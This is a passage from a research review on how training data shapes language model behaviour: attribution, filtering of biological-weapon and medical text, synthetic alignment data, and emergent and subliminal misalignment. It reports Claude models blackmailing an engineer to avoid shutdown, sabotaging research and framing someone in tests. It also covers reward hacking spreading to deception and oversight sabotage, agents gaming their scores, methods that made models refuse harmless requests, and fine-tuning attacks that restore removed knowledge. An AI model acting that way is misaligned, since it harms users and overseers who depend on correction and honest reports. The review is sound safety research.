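Attribution to pretraining data is harder to check. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without all the sentences they could find that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They selected test cases that only the model trained on the full data got right, and counted how many of the ten sentences each attribution method ranked as most influential came from the removed group. In the largest model, the best method reached 86% for phrases such as "there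 are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself". A simple keyword search found the reflexive sentences every time.

For facts, the best result was 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the sentences ranked most influential for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names. These sentences may look wrong to a reader but still have helped, since a model can learn part of such an association from each name separately. Retraining the model without the sentences that supported each fact lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points, so this test did not isolate the source of most facts.

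### Finding the cause of misaligned answers

Attribution has had some success in tracing an unwanted behaviour. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in other areas too. After they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to a varied set of questions were misaligned.

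Misalignment has no standard loss function to differentiate, so the researchers built one. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, had another model score them, and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question. This weighting largely cancels the effect of features that good and bad answers share, such as being in English. They then compared the resulting gradient with the gradient of each training example.

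Removing the most influential fifth of the examples and retraining lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, while removing a random fifth hardly changed it. Each experiment used 12 retrained models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. WildGuard, a program that classifies harmful text, was a less useful guide, because removing the fifth it rated most harmful made no significant difference. The most influential examples also varied between models, so a developer would ideally compute influence scores on the model she intends to train.

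This is good evidence that attribution can find causes, but the model remained misaligned 40% of the time, and even low-scoring examples could produce misalignment when the researchers trained on them alone. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures influence on a concept inside the model instead of on the loss for particular answers. It found examples closer in meaning to the unwanted behaviour, and removing them reduced misalignment in tests that included a real post-training dataset.

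### Order and overlap

An example's effect on a model can depend on when it appears in training. Suppose a model has one parameter that starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway to that example's target. If the targets are 4 and then 0, the parameter goes to 2 and then to 1. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then goes to 2. Without the example whose target is 4, the parameter ends at 0, so that example's effect is 1 in the first order and 2 in the second.

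Influence functions don't account for the order of the training data because they use only the final model. MAGIC does, but its results apply to only one run. It also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and in many standard setups it does not. One workaround is to start the attribution after a few hundred updates, but this leaves out the effect of the earliest data.

Training examples that overlap are also hard to trace. If ten documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, while removing all ten erases the fact. Most methods add up the effects of single examples, so they can give all ten documents a score near zero. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which trained 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed, warns that influence functions may miss such redundancy. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data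 are removed. In Chen and colleagues' tests on an image classifier, its score fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5%.

Text matching also misses the source when a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers.

### When the model generates its own data

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses it learns from, so there is no fixed dataset to remove a response from. If a developer removes one response from step 10, the model at step 11 is slightly different and may write different responses from then on. The removed response's full effect includes those later changes. Gradient methods usually treat the later responses as fixed.

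*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A few supervised examples introduced the association, then a bonus reward for some early responses strengthened it. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded responses reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen responses had no effect.

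Several attribution methods identified the rewarded responses at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well. The training method updates the model based on differences in reward within a group of responses. The bonus created such differences, so steps with a bonus tended to have large gradients. The attribution methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned something, regardless of what it learned.

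Attempts to pick out individual responses were unreliable. After Nautiyal corrected for how fluent the responses were, a score based on gradient direction ranked a response containing "QZXBT" above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in three training runs, where chance is 50%. When he sampled new responses from the second run's model, the figure fell from 62% to 53%. The gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens were more consistent and pointed towards the behaviour in all three runs. This suggests that averaging over a whole response loses the signal, though the test covered only one small model and one artificial word.

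## Choosing training data to produce a wanted behaviour

Attribution estimates which training data caused a behaviour. To produce a behaviour, a developer has to work in the other direction and choose the data before training the model. She can remove data that teach something unwanted, add data that teach something wanted, or use a theory to calculate how to change the mixture. Removal is the most straightforward, because a model has difficulty learning facts that are not in its training data.

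### Removing documents about dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from pretraining data. They focused on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Developers add most safeguards for such models after pretraining, and a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can undo them. The researchers expected that teaching a model knowledge it had never acquired would be harder than undoing these safeguards.

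They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents about risky biology. Over 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents and removed those it classified as risky, which kept much of the harmless biology in the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the main pretraining documents.

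The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they showed the model one answer at a time and compared the probability the model gave each. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense stayed close to those of the unfiltered model.

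O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training safeguards did. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own activations on harmful examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about weapons.

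This is a large improvement on earlier defences, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and a well-funded group could train for much longer. The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it, so a model with a search tool could look up much of the missing information. Circuit breaking blocked this, and the two defences together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. Fine-tuning a model and then putting the answer in the prompt defeated each defence and the combination. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their parameters private could use a filtered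 model's ability to draw on supplied information by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence in it is a problem. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping knowledge of biology.

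Loss masking and token removal are two ways to limit what a model learns from medical tokens in its training data. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens, but the training program leaves them out of the loss, so no update directly trains the model to predict them. In token removal, the program also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal hides more from the model but leaves gaps in the text.

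Both methods need a label for every token, and billions of tokens are too many to label by hand. Rathi and Radford took a sparse autoencoder for an existing model and selected 600 features whose descriptions were medical. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". Running this procedure on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a small classifier on those. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

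Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. To match the largest model, an unfiltered model would need less than a 7,000th of the compute used to train it if the filtering removed tokens, and about a 30th if it removed documents. The effect of both methods grew with scale. When the two methods worsened medical predictions equally, token filtering did less harm to predictions about biology.

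The factor of 7,000 is based on the loss for medical tokens, which the filter acts on directly, so exam questions are a fairer test. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored around chance. Their written answers to medical questions were often nonsense, including a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on their scores in subjects further from medicine.

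Token removal also made the knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford compared it with RMU, a leading unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to randomise its activations on forbidden text. To return the largest model's loss on medical text to that of an unfiltered model, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, compared with 3 times as many after loss masking and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but they tested different safeguards and scored answers to questions instead of measuring loss. The benefit therefore depends considerably on how researchers measure it.

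Rathi and Radford found that token removal made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, even though a model with no medical knowledge might fail to recognise them. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford attribute the success of token removal to the model only having to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. However, the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

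Mistakes by the classifier weaken the filter. A developer can partly compensate by lowering the threshold, which removes more unwanted text but also more harmless text. Some data may also improve a model's medical ability without containing medical facts, and a classifier trained to recognise medical content will miss this data.

These methods suit abilities that depend on facts in a recognisable part of the data. Flattery does not depend on such facts, and removing examples of bad behaviour can have unintended effects on other traits. Developers who want to change a trait therefore usually add data.

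### Adding advice, documents and stories

The effects of added data are hard to predict. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite their documents on risky biology to include false information, then mixed the rewritten documents into the last part of pretraining. They hoped this would further reduce the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it often raised the models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

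*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports more success in changing how a model acts. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team measured this and two similar failures, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They attribute the behaviour largely to a gap in the safety training data, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted by itself and used tools such as email. The team thinks that in this unfamiliar setting the model acted like the AI characters in its pretraining data. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the scenarios when the AI had a name other than Claude.

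The team first generated about 10,000 transcripts of cases like the test, in which the model faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Training on them lowered the average rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The team then generated new responses using a system prompt that asked for careful ethical thought, and deleted that prompt before training. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. The model behaved well in all the transcripts, but in the later ones it more often explained why.

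Another dataset matched the 1% result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. It consists of conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faces a dilemma, for example because breaking a rule would help her reach a reasonable goal, and the model advises her. Claude wrote the conversations, then rewrote each of its answers with a relevant part of its constitution in view. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. A model trained on the conversations without this rewrite misbehaved 19% of the time, so moving the dilemma from the model to the user would have achieved little without the improved answers.

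The model trained on advice also did better than those trained on test-like cases in a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. This matters more than the score on the dilemmas, because training on test-like cases can stop a developer's test from detecting a problem while the model continues to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and the model then almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

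The team also tried material that contained no conversations. They continued pretraining a model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The combination lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 of the stories portrayed good mental health, with characters who set boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether that theme mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

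The experiments with documents and stories started from a higher rate, and their figure of 19% covers only the blackmail test, so it does not show that these methods work less well than advice. The methods can also be combined. In one comparison, models trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage throughout later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Models also learned the constitution's content better from the documents than from the same information arranged as questions and answers. However, the models still gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the character.

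Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to prevent reward hacking if later training rewards it. They ran their experiments mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They also saw improvements in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but those models changed in other ways too.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging account. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was summarising experience, not reporting a controlled comparison, so the account does not identify which kinds of data fail. It is still a good reason to doubt that success on a few fictional dilemmas will carry over to newer models doing long tasks in the real world. Both accounts can be true if some datasets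 generalise well and most do not, in which case the developer's difficulty is telling them apart before training. Lindsey lists predicting how training will shape a model's alignment among the reasons for the team's new priorities.

### Calculating the data from a theory

Kutasov and colleagues found their best dataset by trying many. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead aim to calculate which training examples should have more or less weight to produce a desired change inside the network.

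The calculation uses susceptibilities, which measure how a part of the network responds to a small change in the data. As with the local learning coefficient (LLC), a program samples many parameter settings near the trained one, favouring those with low loss. For a component C, such as one attention head, φ_C is the rise in loss when only that component's parameters move away from their trained values. Its average over the samples indicates how tightly the data constrain the component. The susceptibility of C to a token y in a context x is

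χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance across the samples. If the token had more weight in the data, the sampler would favour settings that predict it well. When φ_C tends to be high in those settings, its average rises and χ is positive. Suppose there are two equally likely samples, with φ_C at 0.1 and 0.3 and ℓ_xy − L at 0.2 and −0.2. The covariance is −0.02, so χ is 0.02. The researchers can therefore estimate the response to a change in the data without retraining the model.

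They put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with one row for each component and one column for each kind of data. A small change in the data weights, Δh, then changes the averages by roughly

Δμ = χ Δh

To find the data for a wanted change, they reverse the equation:

Δh = χ⁺ Δμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the wanted effect or, if no change produces it exactly, the smallest that comes closest. For example, suppose χ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and a researcher wants to raise the second component's average by 0.1 without changing the first component's. The solution is Δh = (−0.1, 0.2), so she gives the first kind of data less weight and the second kind more, and the two effects on the first component cancel.

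Reweighting the data cannot change a component that none of the available data affect, just as no input can move a system outside its reachable set. If the data affect the component only weakly, the equation gives a very large change in the weights, and the linear approximation may no longer hold.

Wang and Murfet tested the idea on a language model with 3 million parameters. One pattern in its susceptibility matrix connected repeated sequences in the data to the induction circuit, the mechanism that continues such sequences. Giving more weight to the tokens identified by the calculation made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented its formation.

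Their second experiment is closer to the problem of generalisation. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two algorithms fit perfectly. One algorithm checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The algorithms classify ")(" differently, because it has equal numbers of each but is not properly nested. Neither the training loss nor tests on similar data can show which algorithm a model has learned.

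If solutions A and B have equal loss, singular learning theory predicts that the odds of A over B after n examples are roughly n^(λ_B − λ_A), where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the solution with the lower LLC. A developer can therefore discourage an unwanted solution by choosing data that raise its LLC. Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affected the LLC of each algorithm the models could learn, then reweighted the examples according to the difference. When they retrained on the reweighted data, the share of models that used each algorithm shifted.

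The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible parameter settings, rather than gradient descent. Wang and Murfet hypothesise a connection between the two, which their results support. An easier solution for the brackets is also available to anyone who knows that the algorithms give different answers for ")(", since they can add that string to the training data with the right label. Patterning would be most useful where nobody can list the cases that distinguish a good solution from a bad one, but Wang and Murfet had to know both algorithms to calculate the weights.

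The method is a long way from use on leading models. Instella-MoE, which is small by commercial standards, has over 5,000 times as many parameters as the language model in the experiment. Nobody knows which internal structure a developer should aim for to get an honest model, which is probably another obstacle. Wang and Murfet also changed the data only once, before training, and leave adjustments during a run to future work.

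Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to reweight, so Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) varied the situations in which an agent starts in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*. They replaced the loss with regret, the difference between the highest possible expected reward and the agent's expected reward. Their agent was a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in others it could be anywhere.

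Late in training, the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, but the susceptibilities kept changing as the network became simpler inside. Tests of behaviour would have missed this simplification. Elliott and colleagues also altered the mix of starting positions and found that positions important early in training helped to cause a later change in the mouse's strategy. Their work mostly measures such responses, and they discuss language models only as a possible extension.

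### Letting AI agents search for a method

Without a theory that works at scale, developers can still speed up trial and error. In one experiment, Anthropic had nine AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the performance gap to a model trained on correct labels.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied this approach to ten failures, including flattery, deception and reward hacking. For each failure, they chose an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters that clearly had the problem. Four agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

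In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, then wrote a short paper describing a training method and its data. A monitor, also based on Claude, examined the code and rejected it if it used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model and shared the result with all five agents.

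Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. For each one, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If one score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and another from 0.5 to 0.6, the fractions are 0.5 and 0.2, and their geometric mean is about 0.32. If either score fails to improve, the overall result is zero, so an agent can't succeed by working on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

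The researchers kept a further benchmark for each failure in files the agents had no permission to read. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these hidden tests. Another AI model invented new scenarios and questioned the trained models over several turns, and it found less of the unwanted behaviour in almost every case. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

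The results generalised only when the agents had several benchmarks to improve. When one team had a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), its best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two other tests of the same failure. Three teams working on jailbreaks had similar results. Two of the jailbreak benchmarks also favoured methods that made the model refuse harmless requests, and the researchers had to exclude those methods with a separate check.

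Methods that clearly damaged general ability were disqualified, but the check was lenient because the samples were small. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The agents therefore reduced the failures but probably made the models less useful.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents found a method that outperformed the best human proposal for all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance and the human researchers closed 20%.

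This comparison is biased in the agents' favour. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. In a more even comparison, some teams of agents started from a human proposal and others chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents hardly needed human ideas for this task.

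The study also tested how much a developer can reduce flattery through data alone, by restricting the agents to supervised fine-tuning but letting them build their own training data. The best method achieved 4.5% of the possible improvement. When the agents could also train the model to match the token probabilities of a teacher version of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%, and with no restrictions it was 26.4%. The best unrestricted method steered the teacher's activations to make it flatter less. This result covers one failure in one small model, but it suggests that how training uses the data can matter more than which examples a developer picks.

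Changing only the training data worked better with a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and could change nothing but the data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset had about 2,400 examples. The model trained on it scored 65% in an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the checkpoint had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to improve its data.

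An agent that works towards a score may also find ways to raise it without improving the model. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent trained the same model again to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. They note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The search works only on a failure that someone can already measure. The agents made progress because a program could score each attempt within minutes. The hidden tests could check the result because people had already defined the failure and written other examples of it. If a problem is new, or was too rare in earlier models for anyone to build a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and each attempt to correct them would take far longer than half an hour.

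## How training on one behaviour changes others

Training that targets one behaviour usually changes others, and the training data often don't determine how far a change should spread. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on answers that contain insecure code. Both a model that has learned to write insecure code and one that has learned to harm the user fit those examples. The training loss doesn't distinguish between them, just as it doesn't distinguish between the two algorithms for classifying brackets.

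A model with two parameters shows how training on one kind of request can change behaviour on others. Its tendency to give a harmful answer is g + c for a coding request and g for any other request. Both parameters start at 0, and every training example is a coding request with target 1. The gradient is the same for both parameters, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at g = c = 0.5. The tendency on all other requests is now also 0.5, although none appeared in training. The narrow solution, g = 0 and c = 1, fits the data equally well but is further from the starting point.

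Language models can learn a narrow solution too, if training penalises the general one. In the research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a team fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice while penalising changes to their output probabilities in other domains. These models did not give misaligned answers to general questions. However, the conference paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one.

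### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case by accident and published it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The main test was eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?"

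Two control datasets helped to narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control is especially informative because only its requests differ from those in the harmful dataset. Betley and colleagues suggested that it had no broad effect because an assistant could give those answers without malicious intent.

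The rate of misalignment depends on the model and the training data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports baseline rates of 9.5% to 23.5% across three families of open models. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice became significantly misaligned, with a rate of 18%. The researchers attribute the low rates to the ordinary chat data they mixed into the training data.

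Many kinds of bad training data can cause broad misalignment, not only insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct or incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect datasets made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so a developer who only skims the data may miss the more harmful examples.

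Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on a representation of misbehaviour already in the model. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that removing a model's refusals in one narrow field can also cause broad misalignment.

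### Villains or ordinary generalisation

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, and bad examples strengthen the malicious ones. To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, the most effective of which they called a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour.

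In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of persona features. The closest matches included stories about villains and domination. In experiments on four open models, steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that a model takes on an evil character during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activation space. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers found no such trend when they gave a model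 an evil persona through a prompt instead of fine-tuning it.

When researchers rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. In one model, the direction associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice was almost unrelated to the direction after training on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the version trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

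These results are good evidence against a single evil persona that every bad dataset strengthens. They are consistent with several personas, or with one that some prompts evoke more than others. The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues reported the layer where it was strongest and averaged scores over groups of prompts at similar distances. However, the pattern appeared in many layers.

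Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed. It also warns that researchers who rely on a single rate can mistake lost ability for a change in behaviour.

Apparent recovery from misalignment can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first reported an equally quick recovery, but then found that differences in the length of the training responses largely explained it. With lengths equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

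### Spread from reward hacking

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad examples or graders. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking, a more ordinary failure. They trained models in realistic coding environments from the company's own reinforcement learning, and models that learned to reward hack there began to misbehave in other ways too.

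Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic tried to correct the problem with later training on human preferences, which left the model misaligned in some contexts but not others. They also report that misalignment spread substantially less when Anthropic told the model during the coding training that reward hacking was allowed.

OpenAI's results were milder. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with real coding tasks, reward hacking increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. The results may differ partly because Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Both results suggest that a developer who finds reward hacking in a coding task should also test the model's honesty in other settings.

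### Traits passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model acquires a trait from training data that contain no visible sign of it, whereas a careful reader can recognise insecure code or bad medical advice. For example, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything else. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists, typically 10,000 of them. It then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

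Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the teacher's activations. They estimated it as

v = average of [h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

where x is a request for numbers and h is the list of activations. During training, the student's activations shifted in nearly the same direction. Undoing the shift in that direction removed more than half of the student's new preference. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

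This explains how a model can pass on a preference for cats through numbers. The vector that makes the model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers the model produces, and this change depends on the particular model. A student with the same starting parameters can lower its loss on those numbers by learning the vector, so it also learns the preference. Other models represent concepts differently, so the numbers usually don't affect them this way.

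The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested how well the vectors for 16 animals steered the original model. Steering success had a correlation of 0.75 with later transfer, and the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer.

The method of fine-tuning matters as well. These experiments mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

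W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α is a scaling factor the developer chooses, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, rank 8 leaves 32,768 numbers to train instead of 4.2 million. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, around 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

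The effect also depended on the prompt. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training at rank 32, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Blank and colleagues likewise saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training, and found that it also needs an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. With plain gradient descent, a few parameters with very large gradients obscure the signal.

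Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to pass on a trait, and experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). But developers often train models on the outputs of other models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI does not disclose the training method that service uses.

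### Personal information

Changing one part of a dataset can affect what a model memorises from the rest. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two other models on text containing email addresses. In their main dataset, each address appeared once. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts and counted the addresses it reproduced. Adding more personal information to the training data made the model reproduce up to about 7.5 times as many of the other addresses.

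When researchers retrained a model without some people's addresses, it could reproduce other people's addresses that it had not revealed before. A company that deletes one person's data on request could therefore expose someone else's.

Some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later text with similar names. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the cases in their experiments. To test the cause, they repeated parts of the training without the text that shared names with 177 such addresses. Only ten of the addresses could then be extracted. The evidence for this effect is strong in this kind of fine-tuning, so a privacy test limited to the newest data can miss leaks of data from earlier stages.

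### Inoculation prompting

Deleting every bad example is not always practical, because a model may also learn something useful from the same dataset. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples but, during training, adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025; Wichers et al., 2025) introduced the method independently.

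If an instruction already makes the model likely to write insecure code, training on insecure examples produces smaller gradients and changes the model's general habits less. In the two-parameter model, if the instruction alone raised the tendency to 0.9, g and c would only have to supply the remaining 0.1, so each would end at 0.05 instead of 0.5.

Wichers and colleagues trained a model on responses that were both playful and brief. They wanted it to learn the playfulness but not the brevity, so they asked for brief answers during training. When they removed that request, the model was almost as playful as one trained normally and had picked up almost none of the brevity.

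Inoculation prompting also reduces emergent misalignment on standard tests. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* applied it to three 6.9-billion-parameter models, and a strong inoculation prompt cut misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. But Tan and colleagues had already suggested that a model might learn to show an unwanted trait whenever a certain cue is present, and such a model would pass a test that didn't include the cue.

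### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

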